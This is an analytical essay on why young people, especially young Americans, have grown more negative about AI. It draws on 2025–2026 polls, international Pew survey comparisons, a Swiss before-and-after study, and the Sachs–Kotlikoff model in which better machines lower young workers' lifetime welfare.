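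Attitudes to AI at work also worsened. Among Gen Z workers, 48% said the risks of AI in the workforce outweigh the benefits, up from 37% in 2025, and only 15% said the opposite. Their trust in AI's output changed little. As in 2025, most (69%) trusted work done without AI more than work done with its help. Their growing concern therefore probably has more to do with how AI will affect jobs or skills than with the quality of its output, although the survey question did not define "risks".

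Both sponsors have an interest in how schools use AI. Improving education is one of the Walton Family Foundation's three areas of work, and GSV Ventures invests in education technology companies. Neither obviously gains from a finding that young people are angry, and Gallup drew the sample from its own random panel. The sponsors' interests are easier to see in the report's advice that employers and educators offer "structured, purposeful AI engagement". The survey did not test whether that would help.

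Gallup interviewed nobody over 29, so the survey cannot show whether 31% is a high level of anger or whether older people also became angrier.

### Teenagers are more hopeful than young adults

In a Pew survey of Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, 36% expected AI to have a positive effect on them over the next 20 years and 15% expected a negative one (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*). When Pew asked adults under 30 a few months later, 20% expected a positive effect and 37% a negative one.

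The difference is just as large when the question is about society. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* reports that 31% of teenagers gave positive answers and 26% negative, compared with 14% and 48% of adults under 30. On both questions, the balance of opinion is nearly 40 points more negative among the young adults, a far larger gap than between any two adult age groups in Pew's data.

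This counts somewhat against the idea that young people dislike AI because they own few assets, since teenagers own even less than people in their twenties. It fits better with the idea that they worry about earnings, if that worry begins when people start looking for work. But teenagers may be more hopeful about the future in general, and Pew recruits them through their parents, who may influence who takes part. According to *Teens admit their true feelings about AI chatbots* (2026), hopeful teenagers expected gains in efficiency, productivity and learning, while worried ones mentioned over-reliance and jobs.

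*Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (Alpizar-Chacon, Keuning and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study in the Netherlands, found a similar difference among 410 students on computing courses. Students at every level of education expressed excitement and optimism, but those in higher education more often reported worry and scepticism, while high-school pupils reported more trust. Teachers passed the questionnaire on and more than three quarters of the respondents were male, so the sample is a poor guide to how common these attitudes are among young people in general.

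### Polls of young adults about work and money

The Institute of Politics at Harvard (Harvard IOP) surveys Americans aged 18 to 29 twice a year. Its fullest set of questions on AI is in the *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), from November. When asked how AI would affect their opportunities, 44% of the 2,040 respondents said it would take opportunities away and 14% said it would create more. The rest expected no change, were unsure or did not answer. Graduates were more likely than people without a degree to expect a loss (49% against 42%), but also more likely to expect a gain (18% against 11%). Graduates seem to have firmer opinions about AI without being more pessimistic overall.

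In the latest poll, from autumn 2026, 64% of respondents said that AI replacing jobs was a serious threat to their long-term financial security, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (2026). More said the same of rising prices (79%), trade wars (68%) and the power of large corporations (68%), according to Peck and Talev's *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump* (2026).

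Talev (2026), in *Youth poll*, reports on a survey of 1,075 adults aged 18 to 34 by Axios and the polling company Generation Lab, conducted around the start of August. In the survey, 27% said that they or someone they know had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Only 3% (about 30 people) said they had lost a job this way themselves. The other 24% knew someone who had. That figure can be high even when job losses are rare, because many people may know of the same case. If 1% of workers had lost a job to AI and each respondent knew 30 workers, about a quarter of respondents would know of a case. Respondents also have to guess why an employer let someone go, or trust the employer's explanation.

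In the same poll, 71% said they were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year before. That figure includes people who were uncomfortable with AI in 2025 and still are.

### The graduation ceremonies of May 2026

In May 2026, graduates at several American universities booed speakers who brought up AI. The first of three well-known cases was on 8 May, according to Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026), when graduates of the University of Central Florida booed the property executive Gloria Caulfield after she told them that AI was "the next industrial revolution". The next day, students at Middle Tennessee State University booed the record executive Scott Borchetta, who told them to "deal with it". On 15 May, graduates of the University of Arizona repeatedly booed Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

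Olivia Malone, who graduated from Arizona, said it was disrespectful to praise AI to students whose university had discouraged them from using it and penalised them when they did (Hollingsworth and Gecker, 2026, *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026*). Sami Wargo of Marquette University, who booed an AI expert there, had applied for about 30 jobs without success. Many of the advertisements asked for people who could "collaborate with AI", but most of her classes had banned it. Maggie Simmons of the University of Denver told Michigan Public that she was concerned about the planet and harm to minority communities as well as jobs. Kareen Gill, a graduate of American University, complained that there were fewer internships and that AI was "making billionaires richer".

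These scenes are weak evidence of what a generation thinks. Booing shows that some people object, but not how many. If one in ten of the about 10,000 graduates who heard Schmidt had booed, those thousand people would have been loud enough to interrupt him. People who liked the speech or did not care had no equally noticeable way to show it. Journalists also had little reason to cover ceremonies where a speaker praised AI and the audience clapped, so the reports cannot show how common booing was among the thousands of ceremonies that spring. New graduates are also a minority of Americans in their early twenties.

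Some of the booing was partly or entirely about things other than AI. Malone said that students around her were shouting about Schmidt's name appearing in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. At Glendale Community College near Phoenix, the audience booed when the president blamed a new AI system for reading out the wrong names, a mistake that would annoy even people with no view on AI. The interviews are more useful than the booing because they show which complaints students make without a pollster listing them first.

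### The reasons and how common they are

*Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z’s trust in AI* (Stewart and Tanner, 2026) gathers survey results on several of these complaints. The table combines its figures with those from the polls above and includes older people's answers where pollsters asked them too.

| Reason | Young people | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 44% expect AI to take opportunities away from them, 14% to create more | – | Harvard IOP |
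| Thinking skills | 42% expect AI to hurt their ability to think carefully, 25% to help it | – | Gallup |
| Thinking skills | 46% of Gen Z workers say AI is making them "dumber" | 39% of all workers | Stewart and Tanner |
| Creativity | 61% say AI will worsen people's ability to think creatively | about 20 points lower at 65 and over | Stewart and Tanner |
| Relationships | 58% say AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | about 20 points lower at 65 and over | Stewart and Tanner |
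| Environment | 49% are extremely or very concerned about the impact of data centres | 37% of all adults | Stewart and Tanner |
| Companies | 68% call the power of large corporations a serious threat to their financial security | – | Peck and Talev |

These figures show how many young people believe AI causes each harm, but not how many dislike AI because of it. A person may agree that data centres damage the environment and still object to AI mainly because of jobs. To find out, pollsters would have to ask people for their main reason in their own words, or check which beliefs best predict whether someone views AI negatively overall.

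A belief can explain why young people are more negative than older people only if more young people hold it. By this test, concern about jobs is a weak explanation. In Pew's June survey, under-30s were about as likely as other working-age adults to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, and only Quinnipiac's question about job opportunities showed a clear gap between them and older adults. The gaps on creativity and relationships are larger, although the gap with people over 65 may be partly due to more of them answering "not sure".

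Young voters are also far more concerned than voters as a whole about AI's environmental impact, according to Yale Youth Poll's *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026), which compared 2,008 voters aged 18 to 34 with voters of all ages. Voters as a whole ranked environmental impact second to last among the risks listed. Both groups ranked misinformation and the loss of independent thinking highest.

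Eight in ten of Gallup's respondents said that AI "designed to mainly complete tasks faster" was likely to make learning more difficult in the future. This figure needs some care because the question's wording nudges people towards a trade-off between speed and learning. Answers were more divided when questions offered both "help" and "hurt". On coming up with new ideas, for example, 38% expected harm and 31% help, according to Gallup's *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs* (2026).

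Young people seem to have become more worried about work and more doubtful about AI's benefits since 2025, which may help explain why their anger rose. The share of workers who saw more risk than benefit rose by 11 points. The share of young people who expected AI to help their creativity fell by 11 points, and the share who agreed that it speeds up work fell by 10, to 56%. The share who expected AI to hurt critical thinking did not change significantly, so this fear is a poor explanation for the rise in anger unless people came to care more about it.

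The worry about relationships has some basis in how teenagers use AI. Stewart and Tanner cite a 2025 report by Common Sense Media, a non-profit organisation, in which a third of teenagers said they had told an AI companion about something important or serious instead of telling a person. Stewart and Tanner also quote young people who look down on others for using AI, including a college student who called it a "red flag". Such disapproval could spread among friends even if nobody's economic prospects changed.

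Stewart and Tanner argue that distrust of AI companies continues an older distrust of social media companies. They point to a 2023 analysis in which the youngest group had lost confidence in large technology firms faster than any other. That makes their argument plausible, but they cite no survey that asked young people whether social media had put them off AI. Their argument also doesn't explain why the young were the least concerned age group in 2021, when they already knew social media well. Distrust of companies is also partly an economic complaint. Gill's remark about billionaires is about who receives the gains, which a person can resent without having lost anything.

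### General gloom

Young Americans' pessimism about AI may be part of a more general pessimism. In Harvard's latest poll, only 9% said the country was heading in the right direction, the lowest figure in the poll's history. For the first time, slightly more expected to be worse off than their parents (27%) than better off (25%). That difference is within the margin of error, but Peck and Talev note that in 2021, 17% expected to be worse off and 39% better off. Trust in the federal government also reached a record low in the spring, when 15% trusted it to do the right thing all or most of the time, the lowest share in more than 25 years (Selker, 2026, *New poll*).

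Young people's worry about AI seems only weakly related to their gloom about the country. In Harvard IOP's November 2025 poll, 84% of young Democrats and 27% of young Republicans said the country was on the wrong track, a gap of 57 points. The gap was only 7 points on whether AI threatened their job prospects (66% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans said it did) and 15 points on whether AI would take away opportunities. Comparing the parties is a rough test, because answers about the country's direction partly reflect whether people like the president.

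In the same poll, 59% of young people saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, compared with 48% for companies moving jobs abroad and 31% for immigration. If these answers reflected only general pessimism, the three figures would probably be similar.

AI is not most young people's main concern either. Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans' Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026) asked them in the spring to name the national issue that concerned them most. Economic issues came first with 28%, and AI does not appear among the categories listed. In the same survey, 70% of students at four-year colleges said that their class would find it difficult to get permanent jobs. This pessimism is economic even if AI did not cause it, so part of the "general gloom" may be worry about money.

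### Party and gender

Young adults lean towards the Democrats, and young Democrats are more negative about AI than young Republicans. Young women are also more negative than young men. In Harvard IOP's 2025 poll, 48% of women and 40% of men expected AI to take opportunities away from them. If party explained the age gap, the gap should disappear when pollsters compare young and old people of the same party.

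No such comparison is available from the youth polls, but a change in the mix of parties could not have caused much of the recent rise. If Democrats' share of the age group had grown by ten points at the expense of Republicans, the overall figure would have risen by only 1.5 points, because 52% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expect to lose opportunities. Gender explains even less of the rise, since the balance of men and women hardly varies from year to year.

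However, young Democrats may have turned against AI because they associate it with President Trump, whose administration supports it. If so, scepticism would have risen mainly among them. Checking this would require several years of young people's answers broken down by party. Worry was also high among young Republicans in 2025, which suggests that hostility to Trump is at most part of the explanation.

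### Familiarity with the tools

Within Gen Z, 59% of people who never use AI are angry about it, compared with 18% of daily users. In the Dutch study, students in higher education who used AI more were also less concerned about its impact on their learning. Young people use chatbots more than older people do and may have had more chances to see them fail, but these findings are the opposite of what we would expect if greater use made people more negative. Part of the reason may be that people who dislike AI avoid it, so the findings do not prove that using AI makes people like it.

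Familiarity with AI cannot be the main reason excitement fell, because excitement also fell among people who seldom use it. Excitement fell by 18 points among daily users, more than in Gen Z as a whole, but it started much higher, at 62%, so they lost less than a third of it. If daily users were 22% of the sample in both years, excitement among everyone else fell from about 29% to 16%, or by nearly half. A year of mistakes and dull prose may well have put some users off, but disappointment spread at least as fast among people with less experience of the tools.

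### Compulsion at school and work

People may resent a tool that a teacher or boss makes them use, which would explain how use could hold steady while enthusiasm fell. Hrynowski told Walsh (*Frustration, Skepticism*, 2026) that schools and workplaces were adopting AI faster than young people were, and that students felt they had to know it even if it made them nervous or angry. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of pupils whose schools had rules on AI rose from 51% to 74%. Among pupils at schools with rules, the share allowed to use AI for schoolwork rose from 55% to 65%.

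Schools that allow AI do not necessarily require it, however, and only 28% of pupils said that their school provided AI tools for schoolwork. According to Hrynowski, students are less anxious and angry, and more excited and hopeful, when a teacher shows them a good way to use AI. The oldest members of Gen Z, who have left school, are the angriest, which suggests that school pressure is not the main cause of the anger.

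Malone and Wargo complained that their universities had told them not to use AI and that speakers and employers then told them they must, which is nearly the opposite of complaining about compulsion. Compulsion at work is still a possible explanation, and would fit the older group's anger. A pollster could test it by asking young workers whether their employer requires them to use AI, then comparing the anger of those who must with that of colleagues who chose to. Gallup found that anger is highest among people who never use AI, which suggests that compulsory use is not the main source, though some non-users may be angry because they feel pressure to start.

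### Age and fear of new technology

Research on earlier technologies suggests that young people would be the least worried about AI. In *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous*, Protzko and Schooler (2023) studied why each new technology raises fears that it will corrupt the young. In two studies with 1,702 participants in total, they found that people with personal experience of a technology were less likely to believe that it corrupts youth.

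*The Golden Age Is Behind Us* reports an experiment in which participants rated an unfamiliar technology more favourably when its description dated it to before their birth rather than after. In three further studies, people's age when a technology appeared strongly predicted their attitude towards it.

Someone aged 25 in 2026 was about 21 when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and someone aged 55 was about 51, so the 25-year-old should be more favourable to AI. The difference between teenagers and adults in their twenties fits this pattern. Pew's results for adults fitted it in 2021 but not in 2026, when under-30s were more concerned than people aged 50 to 64.

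The studies do not rule out such a reversal. Protzko and Schooler asked about harm to young people, which is a different question from whether a 25-year-old fears for her career. But if people are normally more relaxed about technology they meet early in life, whatever has turned young adults against AI must be strong enough to outweigh that effect.

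## Age differences in other countries

In most of the other countries that Pew surveyed in 2025, young adults were less worried about AI than older ones, often by a wide margin. Pew asked its question about concern and excitement in 25 countries, and *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a statistically significant gap between the youngest and oldest adults in 19 of them. The table gives the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited. The last column gives the percentage of all adults who trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively.

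| Country | 18–34 | 35–49 | 50 and over | Gap, oldest minus youngest | Trust own country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 18 | 45 | 59 | 41 | 22 |
| Brazil | 32 | 52 | 60 | 28 | 36 |
| Argentina | 25 | 43 | 51 | 26 | 33 |
| Italy | 34 | 41 | 58 | 24 | 37 |
| Japan | 14 | 16 | 38 | 24 | 41 |
| Spain | 24 | 41 | 45 | 21 | 55 |
| Poland | 24 | 35 | 44 | 20 | 53 |
| Mexico | 25 | 38 | 43 | 18 | 50 |
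| France | 25 | 31 | 42 | 17 | 47 |
| Hungary | 23 | 28 | 40 | 17 | 56 |
| Australia | 42 | 43 | 57 | 15 | 65 |
| Canada | 36 | 37 | 51 | 15 | 64 |
| United Kingdom | 31 | 35 | 46 | 15 | 57 |
| Netherlands | 26 | 23 | 41 | 15 | 68 |
| Germany | 20 | 23 | 35 | 15 | 70 |
| Israel | 14 | 20 | 29 | 15 | 72 |
| Sweden | 24 | 26 | 36 | 12 | 55 |
| South Africa | 26 | 32 | 35 | 9 | 64 |
| United States | 47 | 48 | 54 | 7 | 44 |

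Pew found no significant difference in the other six countries (India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, South Korea and Turkey), but there may still be one. Pew interviewed about 1,200 people per country on average outside the United States, and a gap of seven points could easily go undetected in a sample that small. The American gap was detectable because more than 5,000 people answered.

The United States has the smallest gap in the table because Americans under 35 were more concerned than people their age in any other country listed. Older Americans were less concerned than people over 50 in Brazil, Greece, Italy and Australia.

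In ten of these countries, including Greece and Italy, people over 50 were less likely than young adults to answer the question. Counting only those who answered would raise the figures for older people most, so the true gaps in those ten countries are probably wider than the table shows. Young adults also tended to be more enthusiastic. In Israel, 46% of those under 35 were more excited than concerned, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over.

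Young people had generally heard more about AI, and people who had heard a lot were more often excited, but a large age gap in awareness does not always come with an age gap in concern. In South Korea, 52% of adults under 35 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 6% of those over 50. That difference is almost as large as the one in Greece, which has the widest age gap in concern, yet Pew detected no age gap in concern in South Korea.

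The age at which concern rises also differs between countries. In Japan, Canada and Australia, concern was almost the same among people under 35 and people aged 35 to 49, and much higher among those 50 and over. If anxiety about starting a career were the main influence on people's answers, the youngest group's level of concern should have been noticeably different from the middle group's.

### The 2026 surveys

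Pew repeated its survey in 2026 and extended it to 37 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern has grown in some places. According to *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya* (Horváth, 2026), an article on the Hungarian news site 444, Pew and its partners interviewed more than 42,000 people between February and May, and concern rose among the young in many of the countries. *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission found the same fear among younger workers.

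Concern among Americans under 30 rose by eight points between 2025 and 2026. If concern had risen as much among under-35s in the other 18 countries and stayed the same among older people, older people would still have been more concerned in all 18.

Young people in many other countries became more worried about AI at about the same time as young Americans, which matters for explaining the American trend. President Trump's support for AI or the American market for graduate jobs may partly explain why young Americans soured on it, but neither is an obvious reason for the rise abroad.

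### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

Pew's 2025 figures date from more than two years after the release of ChatGPT, but Switzerland also has survey data from before it. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, put the same questions to 1,514 adults in January and February 2022 and to 1,488 in July and August 2023. A survey company filled quotas for age, gender and language region, then weighted the answers to match the Swiss population. Respondents read about seven decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, what illness a patient has or whether to release a prisoner, and rated on a five-point scale how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each one.

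Across the seven decisions, acceptance fell. The share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 24% to 30%, and the share of answers that only humans should decide rose from 18% to 26%.

In Switzerland in 2022, people aged 40 to 64 rated AI decisions 0.23 points lower than people under 40 did, after adjustment for education, gender, language, digital skills and politics. In 2023 the difference was 0.05 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Baumann and colleagues analysed each survey separately, and the gap may not have changed between them, because the standard errors imply a margin of about 0.24 points either way on the 0.18-point change. If the gap did narrow, younger Swiss people may have soured on AI decisions faster and caught up with the middle-aged, much as young Americans did later.

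Two other results count against a clear shift. In both years, people aged 40 to 64 wanted significantly more human control over such decisions than people under 40 did. People aged 65 and over did not differ significantly from the youngest group on acceptance or control in either year.

The questionnaire introduced AI with examples such as voice assistants, self-driving cars and face recognition. Someone can be happy to use a chatbot to write letters and still not want software to decide who leaves prison, so the study is better evidence about automated decisions than about generative AI. Two surveys 17 months apart also cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of other events in between.

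### Fast-growing and slow-growing economies

If expected gains make people hopeful about AI, young people in fast-growing economies should be more hopeful than those in stagnant ones. They can look forward to more job openings and rising pay, and may expect AI to add to both.

Comparisons between countries seem to support this. Diego-Rosell (2026) reports in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* that optimism outweighed concern across the 37 countries in a Gallup survey, but that people in Western countries were very worried. In a poll that GZERO Media (2026) covered in June, Americans and Canadians were the most negative about AI's effect on society, followed by people in France, Britain and Germany, while views in Nigeria were markedly different. Southern (2026) notes in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* that people in high-income countries were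 more likely to expect job losses than people in middle-income ones.

But rich countries also tend to have older populations, and their older people are more worried than their younger people. In Japan, 28% of all adults were mainly concerned about AI in Pew's 2025 survey, but only 14% of those under 35 were. A national average can therefore overstate how worried a country's young people are.

A fairer comparison is between young people in different countries, and the prediction does badly there. The economies of India, Indonesia and Kenya have recently grown by around 5% a year or more. Pew found no significant age gap in any of these countries, so their national figures are a reasonable guide to the views of their young adults. The shares who were mainly concerned were 19%, 32% and 31% respectively, an average of 27%. The economies of Germany, Japan, Italy, France and Britain grew by about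 1% or less in 2024, or shrank, and an average of 25% of their under-35s were mainly concerned. Even if the share among young adults in the first three countries were five points below the national figures, the two groups of countries would be almost level.

The share of all adults who were mainly excited was also similar across these countries. It was between 14% and 17% in the three fast-growing countries, 16% in Japan and 17% in Germany.

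The United States fits the prediction poorly. Its economy grew by nearly 3% in both 2023 and 2024, faster than any of those five, yet its young adults were the most worried in the table.

China fits the economic explanation better. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) reports that Gen Z in the United States is among the most anxious about the dangers of AI, while Gen Z in China is far less anxious. China's fast economic growth may explain the difference, but so may the Chinese state's control of the news and promotion of AI. Young Japanese people are also relaxed about AI, even though Japan's economy is not growing quickly.

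India's recent trend is also hard to reconcile with the prediction. *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, shows that nervousness about AI products rose by 14 points in India between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other country surveyed, while excitement rose by only 2. India's economy grew fast throughout this period. The survey figures cover all ages, so they do not show whether the change was greatest among young Indians.

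National growth is a crude measure of what young people expect to gain, since most of the gains may go to someone else. Job prospects would be a closer measure of the labour stake, but they do not match levels of concern either. South Africa has one of the world's highest youth unemployment rates, and 26% of its under-35s were mainly concerned, the same as in the Netherlands, where young people find work easily. Perhaps people without a job feel they have little to lose to AI.

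People can expect AI to eliminate jobs without being gloomy about it. In Pew's 2026 survey, 76% of South Koreans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, the same share as in Australia and more than the 71% in the United States, according to Horváth. A year earlier, South Koreans were the least concerned about AI among people in the 25 countries surveyed, with 16% mainly concerned and 61% equally concerned and excited. Unless opinion changed enormously within a year, many South Koreans must expect AI to eliminate jobs and still see a good deal to like in it.

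Young people in poorer countries can be hopeful and worried about AI for reasons that growth figures don't measure. The South African technology site Stuff describes a survey in which young Africans widely believed that AI would improve education. But those who used it more often seemed more worried, and daily users were especially concerned about who owns their data. Gallup found the reverse in the United States, where daily users in Gen Z are the least angry. A 21-year-old student in rural Uganda said, "Slowly by slowly, AI is making us dumb."

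### Who answers, and how

The most quoted international figures on AI come from the Ipsos AI Monitor, a yearly online survey. The 2025 edition surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). 59% of respondents said AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year before, and 52% said these products make them nervous. More than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. Stanford HAI treats this as optimism, although some of these people may expect the change to be for the worse.

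In poorer countries, online surveys tend to over-represent educated people in cities, because people with poor internet connections rarely join survey panels. The AI Index reports that more than 80% of employees in India use AI at work at least semi-regularly. Pew interviewed Indians face to face in the same year and found that only 46% of adults had heard anything about AI. Employees don't represent all adults, but a difference that large suggests the two surveys reached very different parts of the population.

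Surveys of volunteers can be even more lopsided. For *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia*, AlDakheel, Alshehre and colleagues (2026) circulated an open link and analysed answers from 330 Saudis. Of these respondents, 93% used generative AI, more than half were under 29, and nearly two thirds had a bachelor's degree.

This kind of bias would make the stake explanation look stronger. Young graduates in Delhi or Jakarta probably have more to gain from AI than young people in villages, so an online sample will tend to make young people in a fast-growing country look more hopeful than they are.

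Pew's samples avoid most of that problem, but its survey method varied by country. Interviewers spoke to people in person in India, Indonesia, Kenya and seven other countries, and by telephone in Japan, Canada and Europe. Most Americans and Australians answered on a screen. People often give more favourable answers to a live interviewer, and young adults were most concerned in the United States and Australia. Some of the difference in concern between young Americans and young people elsewhere may therefore come from the method. The comparison between young and old Americans is more reliable, since both groups took the survey in much the same way.

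### Trust in government and media coverage

Trust in government might explain national differences better than growth does. In the Ipsos survey, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and the highest figure cited here, Singapore's, was 81%. Pew found the least trust in Greece, at 22%, and twice that share in the United States.

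Pew's figures suggest that trust matters more for older people's views than for young people's. Across the 19 countries in the table, people aged 50 and over tend to worry less where national trust is higher (a correlation of about −0.6), but for people under 35 the correlation is practically zero. Young Greeks are among the least worried although Greece is the least trusting country, and young Australians are among the most worried despite living in one of the more trusting countries. Low trust in government could therefore partly explain why older Greeks and Brazilians are so concerned, but it is a weak explanation for young Americans' concern. The trust figures cover all ages, however, and separate figures for the young might show a link. Within countries, Poushter and colleagues found that people who are excited about AI trust their country more to regulate it, but the excitement could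 as easily be a cause of that trust as a result of it.

The Swiss study offers some evidence on media coverage, because French and German speakers in Switzerland share a national economy but follow different news. In 2022 both groups rated AI diagnosis almost identically, at about 2.75 out of 5. By the summer of 2023 the rating had fallen to 2.33 among French speakers but only to 2.63 among German speakers. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the gap may be partly due to differences in how the news presented AI, though they did not compare the coverage. National growth cannot explain the gap, but the two regions also differ in their politics and local industries.

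## The argument that a share in the gains makes people optimistic

National growth says little about what AI will do for any one person. The argument that young people dislike AI because they stand to gain little from it is about individual stakes, and it has four premises:

1. AI moves income from labour to capital, and from junior workers to senior ones.
2. Young people own little capital and mostly hold junior jobs.
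3. People notice this, or at least believe it.
4. What people believe about their own gains and losses shapes their opinion of AI.

The first two premises are about economics and the other two about psychology. Commentators tend to argue for one pair and take the other for granted. The argument could hold even if AI were not moving any income, because young people who wrongly believed it was eliminating junior jobs could still turn against it. But the argument depends on opinion following self-interest, which decades of research on voters give some reason to doubt.

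McClain and Park found that people of all ages under 65 were about equally likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, so that expectation alone can't explain why the young would be more negative. Young people would also have to think that the losses will fall mainly on people like themselves.

### Versions of the argument

The investor Peter Thiel made a version of this argument in a 2020 email to Mark Zuckerberg and Marc Andreessen, which Fortune (2025) reprinted. He argued that people with no stake in capitalism may well turn against it. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who recirculated the email, blamed student debt and expensive housing for leaving young people with "negative capital" for too long. Thiel was writing about socialism, so his point applies to AI only if young people see AI as part of the system that has shut them out.

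The best-known version of this argument about AI is *AI optimism is a class privilege*, by the web developer Collinsworth (2025). He wondered why colleagues who used the same tools were so much keener on them than he was, and concluded that they expected to benefit from AI rather than be harmed by it. He argued that people have to believe their own jobs are safe to be enthusiastic, which usually means they are senior or well known, and probably not juniors, contractors, illustrators or writers.

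Age matters in this account only because juniors tend to be young, so a 50-year-old illustrator should be as pessimistic as a 23-year-old programmer. Collinsworth writes about job security, not shares or pensions, and much of his essay concerns non-economic harms such as bullying and fake pornography. He acknowledges his own "substantial privileges" but is still a pessimist, which is consistent with his argument because he claims that optimism requires privilege, not that privilege is enough to produce it.

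Part of the claim is close to true by definition, because anyone who thinks AI will be good for them must think it will not ruin them. Researchers can test the claim only if they measure privilege separately from the belief, for instance by job, income or savings.

*AI's entry-level hiring nightmare is another gift to boomers' retirement plans* (Gioino, 2026) covers the economic half of the argument. Gioino writes that AI is raising the value of parents' retirement accounts and may also be keeping their 23-year-old children out of first jobs. Jonny Jonson, a wealth adviser, told her that AI could be "incredibly dangerous" for younger workers and "actually great" for older investors if it keeps share prices rising. Gioino makes no claim about how either group feels about AI, so her article supports only the first two premises.

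The economist Paul Krugman gives money a smaller part. Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, offers five explanations for the American backlash:

- AI companies themselves predicted mass unemployment, partly to impress investors.
- Employers and software firms push AI on people who did not ask for it.
- Data centres are a visible reminder of its costs.
- Technology companies had lost the public's trust before ChatGPT appeared.
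- People associate AI with a few very rich men and with growing inequality.

The first of Krugman's five explanations involves the labour stake, since people who hear that half of entry-level office jobs may disappear will fear for their own. The last is about who gets the gains, but people can object to inequality without having lost anything themselves. None of the five applies only to the young, so the list explains a backlash better than it explains an age gap.

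The argument also has a policy version. In *A Piece of the Machine*, Byrne (2026), a member of parliament, proposes a national AI dividend fund for Britain that would help pay for the machines and share the wealth from them. Byrne opens with the American opposition to data centres and with the Albion Mill, London's first steam-powered mill. Many people thought millers afraid for their trade had burned it down.

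### A model in which better machines make the young poorer

*Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) describes how a technical advance could enrich the old and impoverish everyone born later. In its model, people live for two periods. The young have no skills and earn a wage for unskilled work. They spend half of it and invest the rest in machines and their own training. In old age they live on what their machines and skills earn, so at any moment the old own all the machines and all the skills.

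Production has two stages. Machines (M) and unskilled labour (L) make an intermediate product (N), and firms combine that with skilled labour (S) to make the final output (Q). In the paper's numerical example,

N = L + uM  and  Q = 10 × N^0.6 × S^0.4

where u is the productivity of machines. (The text of the paper gives the first exponent as 0.5, but the figures in its table fit 0.6.) Because L and uM are simply added together, a machine can do anything a young worker can. When u is 1, it does the work of one of them, and when u is 10, the work of ten. Skilled workers are different. The more intermediate product there is, the more valuable they become.

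Sachs and Kotlikoff then let u jump from 1 to 10 without warning. The table shows the economy before the jump, in the period when it happens, and after it has settled. The income of the old is total output minus the wages of the young.

| | Before | When it happens | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine productivity (u) | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| Skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.44 |
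| Total output | 18.11 | 51.88 | 22.66 |
| Wages of the young | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 |
| Income of the old | 13.01 | 49.35 | 20.63 |
| Lifetime welfare of those now young | 5.76 | 5.70 | 4.58 |

Output nearly triples at first, but the wage halves because each young worker competes with machines that do ten times as much as before. The old own those machines, and their income almost quadruples. The young then save half as much, so the next period begins with fewer machines and skills, and output falls. Savers also invest more in machines relative to skills, which lowers the wage further.

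In the long run, output is 25% higher than before the breakthrough, yet every new generation is worse off. Welfare, measured as the square root of the product of consumption in youth and consumption in old age, falls from 5.76 to 4.58, which is equivalent to losing about a fifth of consumption in both periods. Only the people who were already old when the machines improved are better off, with a lifetime welfare of 11.22.

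The later generations consume less when young than people did before the breakthrough (about 1.0, compared with 2.6) but more when old (20.6, compared with 13.0). On this measure they are worse off over a lifetime, because the 60% loss in youth outweighs the 59% gain in old age.

Since the economy as a whole has become more productive, a transfer can make everyone better off. In the paper's example, the government takes 0.25 units of machinery from the old in the period of the breakthrough and keeps it as public property. It uses the machinery's earnings to replace it when it wears out and pays the rest to each young generation in turn. The transfer lowers the welfare of the old from 11.22 to 10.48, still far above 5.76, and raises that of every later generation to 16 or more.

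### The assumptions behind the result

For the wage to fall, machines must be able to replace young workers much more easily than the intermediate product can replace skilled ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when firms readily switch from one input to another as prices change. Sachs and Kotlikoff show that the unskilled wage falls if

elasticity between machines and unskilled labour > elasticity between intermediate product and skilled labour ÷ skilled labour's share of income

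If skilled labour receives 40% of income, the first elasticity must be more than two and a half times the second. If the two are equal, as in the standard formula, better machines always raise the wage.

A lower wage does not by itself make people worse off over a lifetime, because their savings earn more. The paper demonstrates that misery is possible, but small changes in its numbers turn the loss into a gain. The equations of its example imply that long-run welfare changes in proportion to u^(1.5*a* − 1), where *a* is the exponent on N. With *a* at 0.6, a tenfold rise in machine productivity lowers welfare by 21%. Welfare would fall by 44% if *a* were 0.5 and rise by 12% if it were 0.7. Even at 0.6, later generations would gain if young people spent less than a third of their wages instead of half.

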